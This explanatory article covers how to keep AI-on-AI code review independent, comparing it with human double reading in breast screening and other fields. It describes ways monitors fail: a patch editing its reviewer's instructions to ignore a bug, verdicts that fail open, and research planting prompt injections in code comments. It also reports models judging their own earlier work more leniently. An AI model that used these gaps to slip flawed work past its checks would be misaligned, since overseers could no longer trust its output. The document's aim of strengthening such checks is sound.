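# Preserving independent checks when AI systems review other AI systems

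## What makes a check independent, and where can it be lost?

Independent review is an old safeguard in which whoever does the work does not decide whether it passes. For example, a second radiologist reads a scan, or an outside auditor examines a company's accounts. Software teams now apply this to AI systems by having one model write code, a proof or a plan and another judge whether it is good enough. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on coding agents that run unattended, calls this the split between maker and checker. Using two models does not by itself make the check independent. Even an independent check can fail to prevent a mistake if its objection is lost before a decision is made or if nobody has to act on it.

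### The parts of a check

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) works through an example in which a program's timestamps lose their timezone. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, gets the bug report and writes a patch. The patch becomes a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the shared code. A second model could then read the patch and return an opinion, and a small program could merge the patch or hold it back based on that opinion.

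The coding agent is the generator, the AI system whose work is under review. The second model is the reviewer, though a person can also fill that role. Research papers also call the reviewer a verifier, judge, critic or monitor. The reviewer returns a verdict: pass, fail or no judgement, with any reasons. The orchestrator is the program that hands out tasks, collects verdicts and decides what happens next, and in many systems it is itself a language model. A handoff is any transfer of work, evidence or a verdict from one component to the next. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a basic loop in which rejected work goes back to the generator with feedback and the generator tries again, until the reviewer accepts the work or the permitted attempts run out.

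The timestamp patch also suggests what a reviewer is for. Afoud and Wu describe a fix that passes its own test but breaks three others that relied on the old format. Running the full set of tests catches that without a second model. But no test can settle whether the patch fixes the bug or only satisfies the test that came with the bug report, so a reviewer has to judge that.

Arrangements like this are already common. Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, does more than one in five of the code reviews there, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests with an AI author and at least one AI reviewer in public records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. That was 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests it could identify, and its data did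 not show whether a human had also looked at the patches. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) included human reviews in its data on 33,596 agent-written pull requests, all from repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI, so about one in six had a human reviewer on record, though someone may have read a patch and merged it without leaving a comment. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In that survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

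### Five conditions

A check on the timestamp patch is independent, and does some good, to the extent that five things hold:

1. The reviewer's errors differ from the generator's.
2. The reviewer forms its own view from the evidence.
3. The party under review does not appoint the reviewer or edit its instructions.
4. The verdict arrives intact.
5. The verdict has force, so that a "fail" changes what happens next.

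Real systems break every one of these, usually for a respectable reason.

Under Afoud and Wu's shorter test of independence, the verdict must come from a component separate from the one that did the work, and it must be binding. In their pilot study, the judge was another call to the same small model, with the same settings and the same tool outputs. They grant that this meets their rule in letter but violates it in spirit, since such judges "share the actor's blind spots". *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system in which a model checks an agent's pending actions against a written policy, deliberately matches the reviewer to the agent's vendor and tier, so that any improvement comes from the method and not from a stronger model. That is good experimental practice, but a team that copied the pairing into production would give up whatever protection a different model offers.

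On GitHub, the product that writes a patch often reviews it too. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot-written pull requests that got any AI review. For patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same-product share was 0.5%. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) upgraded the automatic reviews of patches from Copilot's own cloud agent from a limited version to a full one. Because one product may run several models and two products may share one, these figures don't show how often the same model wrote and reviewed a patch. They also don't show how often the generator and reviewer go wrong on the same items (correlated errors), which has to be measured separately. A check in ordinary program code, such as a test suite, avoids the model's blind spots but misses any error its author did not think to test for.

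A reviewer can be a very different model and still have no independent evidence. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a setup in which one agent writes a formal specification, a second agent writes code, and the proof checker of the programming language Dafny tests whether the code meets the specification. If the agents worked separately, a successful proof is some evidence that both understood the task the same way. In one run, the second agent's code just called the first agent's definition. Dafny would have accepted the result, and the proof would have been valid, but it would have been no evidence that the two agents agreed.

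More ordinarily, a check loses independence when the reviewer relies on records the generator wrote. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) considers the rule that an agent must not mark a customer's consent as logged without explicit consent. The database has a field for this, but the agent fills it in, so the field shows only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented. The paper's remedy is to use only fields that the surrounding infrastructure writes and the agent cannot. This is a matter of provenance, the record of where a claim came from and whether anyone has verified it. In the timestamp example, a reviewer that reads "all tests pass" in the agent's summary knows much less than one that runs the tests. Vague instructions can also weaken a check. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told only to check whether the output is good "will rubber-stamp" it, though this advice is based on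 experience, without measurements.

Appointment and editing are problems for coding tools as well as for auditors, who depend on the clients they audit. In July 2026, GitHub changed Copilot's reviewer to read a team's custom instructions from the head branch, which contains the proposed change, instead of the base branch, which contains the code the team has already accepted (GitHub, 2026). GitHub made the change so that teams can try out new instructions without merging them first. A patch can therefore, it seems, include an edited copy of the instructions for its own review, although GitHub does not say so. An agent repairing the timestamps could add a line telling the reviewer to ignore the parser. GitHub's announcement gives no indication that any agent has done this.

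Anthropic's Code Review, which posts comments on pull requests, takes instructions from a file in the repository. The file can list places where the reviewer should post no findings, and Anthropic's documentation lists "machine-authored branches" as a common candidate. Excluding those branches is reasonable for a team that wants fewer trivial comments, but it removes the check for a team that wants its coding agents reviewed. Claude Code can also start a review of its own changes without a human typing the command, and the findings come back into the same conversation. This is useful for catching slips, but the agent that wrote the code then decides when the review happens and receives the findings first.

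Verdicts also go missing. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes experiments in which a model checks decisions that agents have passed along. A verdict that the software cannot parse counts as "no flag", because a real monitor that produced no verdict would have raised no alarm. Engineers call this failing open, while treating a missing verdict as a rejection is called failing closed. Anthropic's Code Review gives a review that crashes or runs out of time the same "neutral" status as a completed one. A person can see from the title that the review failed, but a merge program that reads only the status will miss it. Once an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, the service skips the review and leaves a comment. Findings can also be lost in part, and Anthropic's post on coordination patterns warns that critical details often disappear or get summarised away when findings pass through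 an orchestrator several times.

Reviewers also differ in whether they can block or approve a merge. Anthropic's reviewer never blocks one; a team that wants it to must write code that reads the severity counts and acts on them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call". GitHub's documentation describes Copilot's reviews as comments that, by default, do not count toward the approvals a repository requires. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to make Copilot's approval count like a human's, using an option announced in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The approval lapses when new commits arrive, and administrators can limit it to certain files. With this option, Copilot can let a patch through but usually cannot block one, because a human can still approve it. PyTorch, the machine-learning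 library, now also lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Models may propose what to check and may audit the evidence, but ordinary program code computes every verdict, and no model can award a pass. This kind of check is a gate, meaning that program code enforces it and the generator cannot get past it without approval. A gate enforces a verdict but does not improve its quality, so if a reviewer shares the generator's blind spots, the gate will let through the errors they both miss.

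### How much error is left

A simple formula puts the pieces together:

remaining error = p(1 − s·d·u·r)

The generator's error rate, p, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The reviewer flags a share s of those wrong outputs. A share d of the flags reaches the orchestrator or the generator intact, and a person or program acts on a share u of the flags that arrive. A share r of the flags acted on ends with the error fixed or the output blocked. The product s·d·u·r is the share of errors that the whole system removes.

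Suppose the coding agent writes 1,000 patches and p is 10%, so 100 are wrong. If the reviewer flags 90% of the errors and the pipeline loses nothing afterwards, 90 of the bad patches get fixed or stopped and 10 get through, which lowers the error rate to 1%. Suppose instead that the reviewer flags 45% of the errors, 90% of its flags arrive, and the agent acts on half of those and fixes every error it acts on. The reviewer then flags 45 bad patches, about 40 of the flags arrive, and about 20 lead to a repair. Roughly 80 bad patches remain, an error rate of 8%, so reviewing every patch has removed only about a fifth of the errors.

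With a perfect reviewer in the leaky pipeline (d = 0.9, u = 0.5), 5.5% of patches stay wrong, the same share as with the mediocre reviewer (s = 0.45) in a completely repaired pipeline. A team that only looks for a better reviewing model may therefore be working on the wrong factor.

Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so numbers borrowed from other studies can mislead. The relevant s is the share of this generator's errors that this reviewer flags. A reviewer may catch 90% of the bugs that researchers plant but far fewer of a sibling model's bugs, if both models tend to treat the same mistakes as correct. Similarly, u depends on which flags arrive, and if most of them are for glaring bugs, the figure will be too high for subtle ones. Multiplying an s from one study by a u from another gives a rough guide at best. The factor r also needs care, because a rejection does not by itself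 produce a right answer. In Afoud and Wu's small pilot of 47 runs, program checks issued 24 rejections, eight of which led to a different answer that the checks then accepted. An agent that gives up also counts toward r, since no wrong output gets out, but its user still has no patch.

The formula leaves out false alarms, where a reviewer flags correct work. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write checking programs, includes a checker that rejects a permitted read-only query because the agent that wrote it left the tool off the list of allowed tools. At worst, good work is discarded after a false alarm, or the generator tries to "repair" something that was not broken. Since most outputs are correct, even a low rate of false alarms can matter. Suppose the reviewer in the good case above also flags 5% of the 900 correct patches, and the agent spoils one in five of those while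 trying to fix them. That makes nine new bad patches, nearly as many as the ten that slipped through. The formula also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a misspelt comment or a security hole.

### Why evidence about people comes into it

Much of what we know about second checks comes from checks done by people. Breast-screening programmes and audit regulators have decades of data on outcomes, such as tumours found later that the first reader had missed, and companies that failed after their accounts passed audit. AI systems that review other AI systems are too new to have a comparable record. The human record also covers questions that apply directly to AI review, such as whether a second reader should know the first reader's conclusion.

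The analogy is weakest for s. Two radiologists have trained in different places, seen different patients, and get tired at different hours, whereas two copies of a model share the same training. When Afoud and Wu reran two of their agent configurations with the randomness in the model's word choice turned off, the second pass reproduced the first exactly, which no pair of doctors would do. A human figure for what a second look catches is therefore likely to overstate what a model catches when it reviews its own copy, though it may be more accurate for two models from different makers.

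Human reviewers are also careful because they fear for their careers and can be held legally liable. An auditor who signs off false accounts can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. A model that passes a bad patch loses nothing, so it lacks this reason to be careful. But it also has no client to keep happy and no senior colleague to offend, so some of the human failures may not arise.

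## How much does a second human reader or second opinion catch?

Breast screening offers the best evidence, because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram and then record which women turn out to have cancer. In one year of English records, the second reader alone caught about 9% of the cancers found. Second opinions on biopsies and fingerprints also catch errors, but the figures come from test sets rather than everyday work.

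### How two people read a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Most women who go to a screening clinic for one have no symptoms, and readers find cancer in fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened. In England, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, two trained readers look at each mammogram, and each reader must read at least 5,000 a year. Most readers are radiologists, but some are specially trained radiographers.

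Each reader decides whether the woman needs more tests. If both think she doesn't, she gets the all-clear and waits for the next screening round. If both think she does, the clinic usually calls her back, which doctors call recall. The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the clinic calls back. (Machine-learning researchers use "recall" for the share of real cases that a system finds, which doctors call sensitivity.) If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where somebody else settles it. Of the 46 English centres in the CO-OPS trial, which studied reader fatigue, 13 gave disagreements to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall, to keep recalls down.

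A recalled woman has more imaging. If it looks suspicious, she has a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine. Nobody knows whether the readers were right to recall her until this follow-up is done. If the readers miss a cancer, the woman may find a lump before her next screening. Doctors call a cancer found between screenings an interval cancer.

### What the second reader adds

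Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of routine records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but after arbitration the centres recalled only 4.08%. The centres found 7,055 cancers, and in 627 of those cases (8.9%) only the second reader had wanted to recall the woman.

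The second reader therefore found additional cancers, while the whole procedure recalled about 5,400 fewer women than the first reader would have alone. Recalls fell because arbitration threw out many of the first reader's false alarms as well as the second's. The same pattern appears in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women at 22 centres where the two readers worked independently. Among women who had been screened before, the first reader recalled 3.90% and the second 3.61%, but the final recall rate was 3.01%. However, arbitration sometimes dismisses a woman who does have cancer.

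*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings in a Dutch region that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Neither reader knew the other's conclusion. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second reader's extra recalls led to another 82, a gain of 13%. But the recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%, and 530 more women came back for tests that found no cancer. About 13% of the women recalled only by the second reader had cancer, compared with 21% of those recalled by the first.

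In the previous section's formula, s is the share of the *first reader's misses* that the second reader catches, which neither the English 9% nor the Dutch 13% measures. Calculating s requires knowing how many cancers both readers missed. The Dutch study traced 162 interval cancers, and a separate re-check of the mammograms had found six more cancers. In total, 866 women had cancer, and the first reader missed 250 of them. The second reader caught 82 of those 250, or about a third.

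That third is a harsh measure, because no reader could have seen many of the missed tumours. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that when radiologists go back to old mammograms knowing where a tumour later appeared, they can see it in 20–25% of interval cancers. If that holds for the Dutch women, only about 120 to 130 of the first reader's misses were visible at all, and the second reader caught roughly two thirds of them. This estimate is rough because the visibility figure comes from other programmes, but it suggests that many of the tumours both readers miss don't show on the mammogram. Code reviewers have an advantage because a bug is always somewhere in the program, though the patch may not contain the evidence needed to recognise it.

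Older studies give similar or lower figures. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pool three studies from the era of film mammograms and put sensitivity at 75% for one reader and 83% for two, so the second reader again caught about a third of the cancers the first missed. In one of those three studies, Duijm and colleagues' *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009), sensitivity rose only from 63.9% to 68.6%, which is about an eighth of the missed cancers. The benefit in that study also depended heavily on who the second reader was. Two of its eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

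The guideline panel thought double reading helps most when the readers are less experienced. It noted that when both read 5,000 or more mammograms a year, double reading increases recalls and false positives. The English data don't fit this well, since all the English readers meet that threshold and recalls fell. The strictness of arbitration at the English centres probably explains the difference.

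All these comparisons share a weakness, which is that they treat the first reader's decisions in a two-reader system as those a single reader would have made. Coolen and colleagues concede that radiologists might read differently without the "safety net" of a colleague. Lone readers might take more care, in which case the studies overstate what the second reader adds. They might also recall more women to be safe, in which case the studies understate how many false alarms the second reader prevents.

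### Why more detection is not all gain

The cancers that only the second reader found in England tended to be less dangerous. About 30% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the others. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm rather than 16.7 mm, and had reached fewer lymph nodes. They were also less aggressive. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that 32% were of the lowest grade, compared with 25% of the invasive cancers that the first reader flagged.

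This can be good news, because a small tumour is easier to treat. But some small tumours, though real cancers, would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Doctors call finding one of these overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery or radiotherapy she didn't need. *The benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (Marmot, Altman and colleagues, 2013), a review of British screening, calls overdiagnosis the major harm. *Screening Reduces Breast Cancer Deaths, at the Cost of Overdiagnosis* reports the review panel's estimate that screening leads to about three overdiagnosed cancers for each breast cancer death it prevents.

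That ratio is for screening as a whole. It could be worse for the extra cancers the second reader finds, because they tend to be mild. Nobody can tell from a biopsy which woman is overdiagnosed, so we don't know how many of the 627 in the English study were. But it would be wrong to dismiss them all as overdiagnosis, because more than half of the extra DCIS was high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive.

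Finding each extra cancer took about 1,280 second readings in England and about 1,210 in the Netherlands (the number of women divided by the number of extra cancers). That is considerable work, but it is still fairly cheap. A Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that went on the radiologists. If the second reader accounts for half of the radiologists' share, the reading time for each extra cancer cost less than about €4,000, before the cost of following up the false alarms.

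A smaller study from Barcelona, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* by Posso and colleagues, found no significant gain in detection from a second reader. In 28,636 digital mammograms, two readers found 148 cancers and one reader would have found 137. Coolen and colleagues report that the study concluded double reading was not cost-effective.

But 11 extra cancers on top of 137 is a gain of 8%, close to the English figure of just under 10%. The studies mainly differ in size. If one treats the two Barcelona totals as separate samples, chance alone would typically move the difference between them by about 17 cancers, so a gain of 11 is too small to distinguish from chance. To detect an 8% gain reliably by comparing two separate groups of women, a trial would need about 2,500 cancers in each group, or roughly half a million mammograms per group. A study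 of Barcelona's size could have ruled out a very large benefit, and it is informative about costs, but it cannot show that the second reader finds no extra cancers.

The study's interval cancer counts also need care. It put them at 16 with two readers and 27 with one, a difference of 11, which is also the number of cancers credited to the second reader. The calculation appears to have moved those 11 into the interval column for single reading, on the assumption that all of them would have surfaced before the next round, though some might not have.

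### When AI takes over part of the reading

Radiologists are scarce, so several countries have tried using AI for some of their work. The most informative trial so far is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half got standard double reading. For the other half, the commercial AI system Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

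*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists read mammograms that software had scored for risk. One radiologist read each mammogram scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but it hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on, which radiologists were instructed to do only at the end of the reading. The researchers told the radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For 342 women, the software failed to produce a score, and their mammograms went to ordinary double reading.

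The final results came out in January 2026, after every woman had been followed for two years. The table combines figures from Hernström and colleagues with the interval cancers reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts of interval cancers.

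| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported procedure removed the second human reader from more than nine in ten mammograms and needed 44% fewer readings overall. Yet screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with almost the same number of false alarms.

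The result for interval cancers is weaker than some of the publicity suggests. Before the trial began, its researchers decided that AI-supported reading would pass if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than that of double reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading passed. The press release on ecancer states that AI-supported reading "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval includes no difference.

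In the first two rows of results, the AI arm found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer surfaced over the next two years. Together, the rows give 420 known cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest would be cancers that standard reading missed and that would have surfaced after more than two years, or never. The difference also makes the AI arm's sensitivity look better (80.5% against 73.8%), because every extra cancer found counts as a success, even if it would never have caused harm.

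The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. The AI arm found no more low-grade DCIS than the standard arm, but it found 12 more cases of high-grade DCIS and ten more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. But 33 of its 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The next screening rounds should help show how many of the extra cancers AI just found earlier, since those cancers should be missing from later rounds.

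MASAI changed several things at once, so it does not show that a second human reader is useless. Radiologists in the AI arm could use risk scores to decide where to look harder, and they had marks on the image. No group had a single radiologist without AI, or two radiologists with AI on every mammogram, so the trial's results cannot be traced to any one change. In two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, one human plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers than two humans. Hernström and colleagues suggest that different software, or the way the radiologists used it, may explain MASAI's larger gain.

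The radiologists often overruled the software. They recalled only 39% of the women in its extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If they had recalled every woman in that group, the AI arm would have had many more false positives.

Hospitals are starting to use AI in breast cancer screening before the remaining questions are answered. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched a £10 million trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix* but warned that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

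### Second opinions on biopsies and fingerprints

Pathologists, who examine biopsies under a microscope, disagree about diagnoses more than one might hope. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation of breast histopathology*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) simulated second opinions using diagnoses that 115 pathologists had made on a set of 240 breast biopsies. An expert panel had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy. The researchers paired one pathologist's diagnosis with another's, and if the two differed, a third pathologist's diagnosis settled it.

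A single pathologist reading breast biopsies disagreed with the panel 24.7% of the time. A second opinion on every biopsy reduced that to 18.1%, eliminating about a quarter of the errors. The rate was lowest, at 14.3%, when both opinions came from pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week. Part of that improvement must come from having a better first reader.

Second opinions also helped even when limited to biopsies that the first pathologist called abnormal. This cut the share of harmless biopsies that received too serious a diagnosis from 12.9% to 6.0%. But it can't catch abnormalities the first pathologist missed in biopsies reported as normal, since nobody looks at those slides again. Restricting second opinions to diagnoses of invasive cancer produced no significant improvement.

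Biopsies with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that fall short of cancer, were the hardest to classify. Single pathologists misclassified 52.2% of them, and the rate stayed above 34% under every second-opinion strategy. The test set contained far more of these biopsies than pathologists normally see, so the overall error rates are higher than they would be in everyday practice. The pathologists also saw only one slide per case and could not ask for more, which they could do in a hospital.

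In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), fingerprint examiners wrongly ruled out true matches much more often than they declared false ones. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair included a print of the kind left at crime scenes. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and only five examiners made this error. Examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person, and 85% of them did so at least once.

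Because several examiners had judged the same pairs, the researchers could work out that an independent second examination would have caught every false match and most of the wrong exclusions. A second check works best on errors like the false matches, which no other examiner repeated. Other examiners did repeat some of the wrong exclusions, presumably because the prints themselves were misleading.

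This only helps if somebody does the second examination. A laboratory that re-examines only declared matches would catch the rare error that can convict an innocent person, but it would leave all the wrong exclusions uncorrected. The examiners also knew that they were taking a test and that nobody's case depended on the answer. An examiner who knows that a colleague has already declared a match may judge differently.

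### Disagreement, correction and outcome

Counting disagreements can easily make second opinions look more useful than they are. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and colleagues, 2017) covers 286 patients whose doctors had referred them to the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital. The clinic's final diagnosis was the same as the referring doctor's for 12% of patients, a refinement of it for 66% and distinctly different for 21%. These figures show how often two sets of doctors differed, though news reports often present such figures as rates of misdiagnosis. The clinic had more information and time, so it was probably right more often, but its changes were not necessarily corrections. The study also did not show whether the patients got better.

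In the English screening data, the second reader wanted to recall 11,562 women whom the first reader had passed, which led to 627 cancer diagnoses. Counting each of these disagreements as a caught error would overstate the benefit about eighteenfold. Although all 627 diagnoses were correct, only some of those women will live longer because of the second reader. Others would have done just as well with a later diagnosis, and some had treatment they never needed.

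The same confusion can arise in AI code review. The number of comments a reviewer leaves on patches measures disagreements. To count corrections, someone has to establish which comments pointed to real bugs and whether the patches then improved. The outcome a software team cares about is fewer failures once the code is in use, and a reviewer could fix hundreds of real bugs without reducing failures much if the bugs were trivial.

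Even in breast screening, after decades of double reading, there is little evidence on outcomes. The European Commission's guideline panel estimated that for every 100,000 mammograms, double reading finds 37 more cancers, prevents 48 interval cancers and produces 443 more false positives. (The first two figures come from different sets of studies, which is why the number of interval cancers prevented exceeds the number of extra cancers found.) The panel found no estimate of the effect on deaths from breast cancer. When its members voted on how large the benefits were, ten chose "small", nine chose "moderate" and one abstained.

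A University of Warwick study could fill part of this gap. It links English screening records from 1988 to 2016, a period in which the programme moved from one reader to two, to cancer and death records. MedPath's *Patient Outcomes from Second Film-readers and Test Threshold Relaxation in Breast Screening* lists overdiagnosis and deaths among the main outcomes. The registry marks the study as completed, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The analysis of deaths depended on the researchers getting more funding.

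## Should the reviewer know what the first one concluded?

In the English screening data, the second reader could see the first reader's decision for about two thirds of the women. The rest had blinded review, in which the second reader does not know what the first concluded. Blinding is easy to do, and people copy each other less when blinded, but whether patients benefit depends on how the clinic settles the extra disagreements. The case for blinding is stronger with AI, because models often rate work more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own.

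### Blinded readers disagree more

From July 2009 to July 2011, a Dutch screening region alternated each month between blinded and non-blinded reading. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* compares the two methods across 87,487 mammograms. Alternating by month is a weaker design than random assignment, but it let one programme try both methods on similar women. The region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged.

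Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Discrepant screening mammography assessments at blinded and non-blinded double reading*, estimated what arbitration would have changed. A third radiologist looked back at the cases, out of 84,927 mammograms, where the first two readers had disagreed, and decided which of those women should have been recalled.

| | Blinded | Non-blinded | Blinded, with arbitration | Non-blinded, with arbitration |
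|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Sensitivity | 83.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 72.7% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.3% | 23.2% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Without arbitration, blinded reading found about one more cancer and recalled about six more women per 1,000 screened. In the original comparison, the gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the gain in cancers found at screening was not.

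The readers disagreed about 830 of the 1,452 women recalled under blinded reading, but only 346 of the 1,188 recalled when the second reader could see the first decision. Agreed recalls rose from 622 to 842, presumably because second readers copied some recalls, but that explains less than half of the fall in disagreements. The rest of the fall suggests that second readers often accepted an all-clear for women they would otherwise have flagged, some of whom had cancer.

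Only the first of these effects appeared in England, where *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared blinded and non-blinded reading in 1,119,191 women. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her, the second agreed 74.7% of the time when the first reader's decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader did not want to recall her, the second did about 2.3% of the time either way.

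In England, blinding was associated with slightly fewer recalls (3.96% against 4.16%), the opposite of the Dutch result. English centres arbitrate disagreements, so a second reader who copies a mistaken recall can keep it from reaching an arbiter who would have dismissed it. Sensitivity was practically the same either way. The English comparison is weaker than the Dutch one because centres chose whether to blind the second reader. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, so the centres probably differed in other ways. Still, six centres that used both methods showed a similar fall in recalls with blinding.

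Blinding produces more disagreements. A screening programme can then find more cancers by letting either reader trigger a recall, or have fewer false alarms by sending disagreements to arbitration. In the Dutch figures, blinded reading with arbitration had the same sensitivity as non-blinded reading without arbitration, and recalled about a fifth fewer women. A software team that blinds its reviewers can likewise let any objection block a patch or send disagreements to a third reviewer.

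Blinding is also easy to undo. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves, and European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding. Blinding is easier to enforce with a model because it sees only its input, but a reviewer that can open files may still find the generator's conclusions in the pull request description or code comments.

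### Double-checks that start with the answer

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a child gets it. In an independent check, each nurse works out the drug and dose separately. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this is 5 ml, can you confirm?"

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses they watched. Most of these doses got one, but only 36 (1.0%) got an independent check. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, and the rest got an incomplete check or none.

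The required checks had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Since only 231 doses went without a complete check, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work better, because 36 is far too few. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

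Where policy did not require a double-check, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. This might mean people check more carefully when they have a reason to. But nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful in general.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows in more detail how these checks fail. In the simulations, the double-check could still have stopped 29 errors made while ordering or preparing a drug, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses went over the step containing the error and did not notice it.

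Few studies have measured what independence adds. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found that only three of the studies it reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. A later randomised simulation with 82 nurses found that independent double-checks caught 78% of planted errors, compared with 66% for single checks. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited. Less experienced nurses did no better in pairs, partly because they checked less well when they knew a colleague would check after them. The trial did not include primed checks, so it does not show how much priming would reduce the benefit of a second check.

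### A model rating its own earlier work

Every AI reviewer works from a context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. In a chat, each turn in the context is marked as the user's or the model's. A developer who wants a coding agent to check its patch can ask "is this correct?" at the end of the same conversation, which takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the earlier text. Or the developer can open a new conversation and paste in the patch.

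*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters by having ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code patches and computer actions. In the baseline format, the work appeared in the user's turn of a fresh conversation. In a second, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the work and rated it in the same response. The researchers could compare ratings of the same work, so differences in quality don't explain the results.

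Some of the code tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests that show whether a patch works. For other tasks, the researchers used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads. They hid comments in the code, written as if by its maintainers, that asked for something insecure, such as an unsafe database query. They kept only the cases where the model obeyed, then asked it to judge the compromised patch. The computer tasks included phishing emails, fake virus warnings and an office simulation in which an agent could leak confidential documents.

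The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well ratings separate good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

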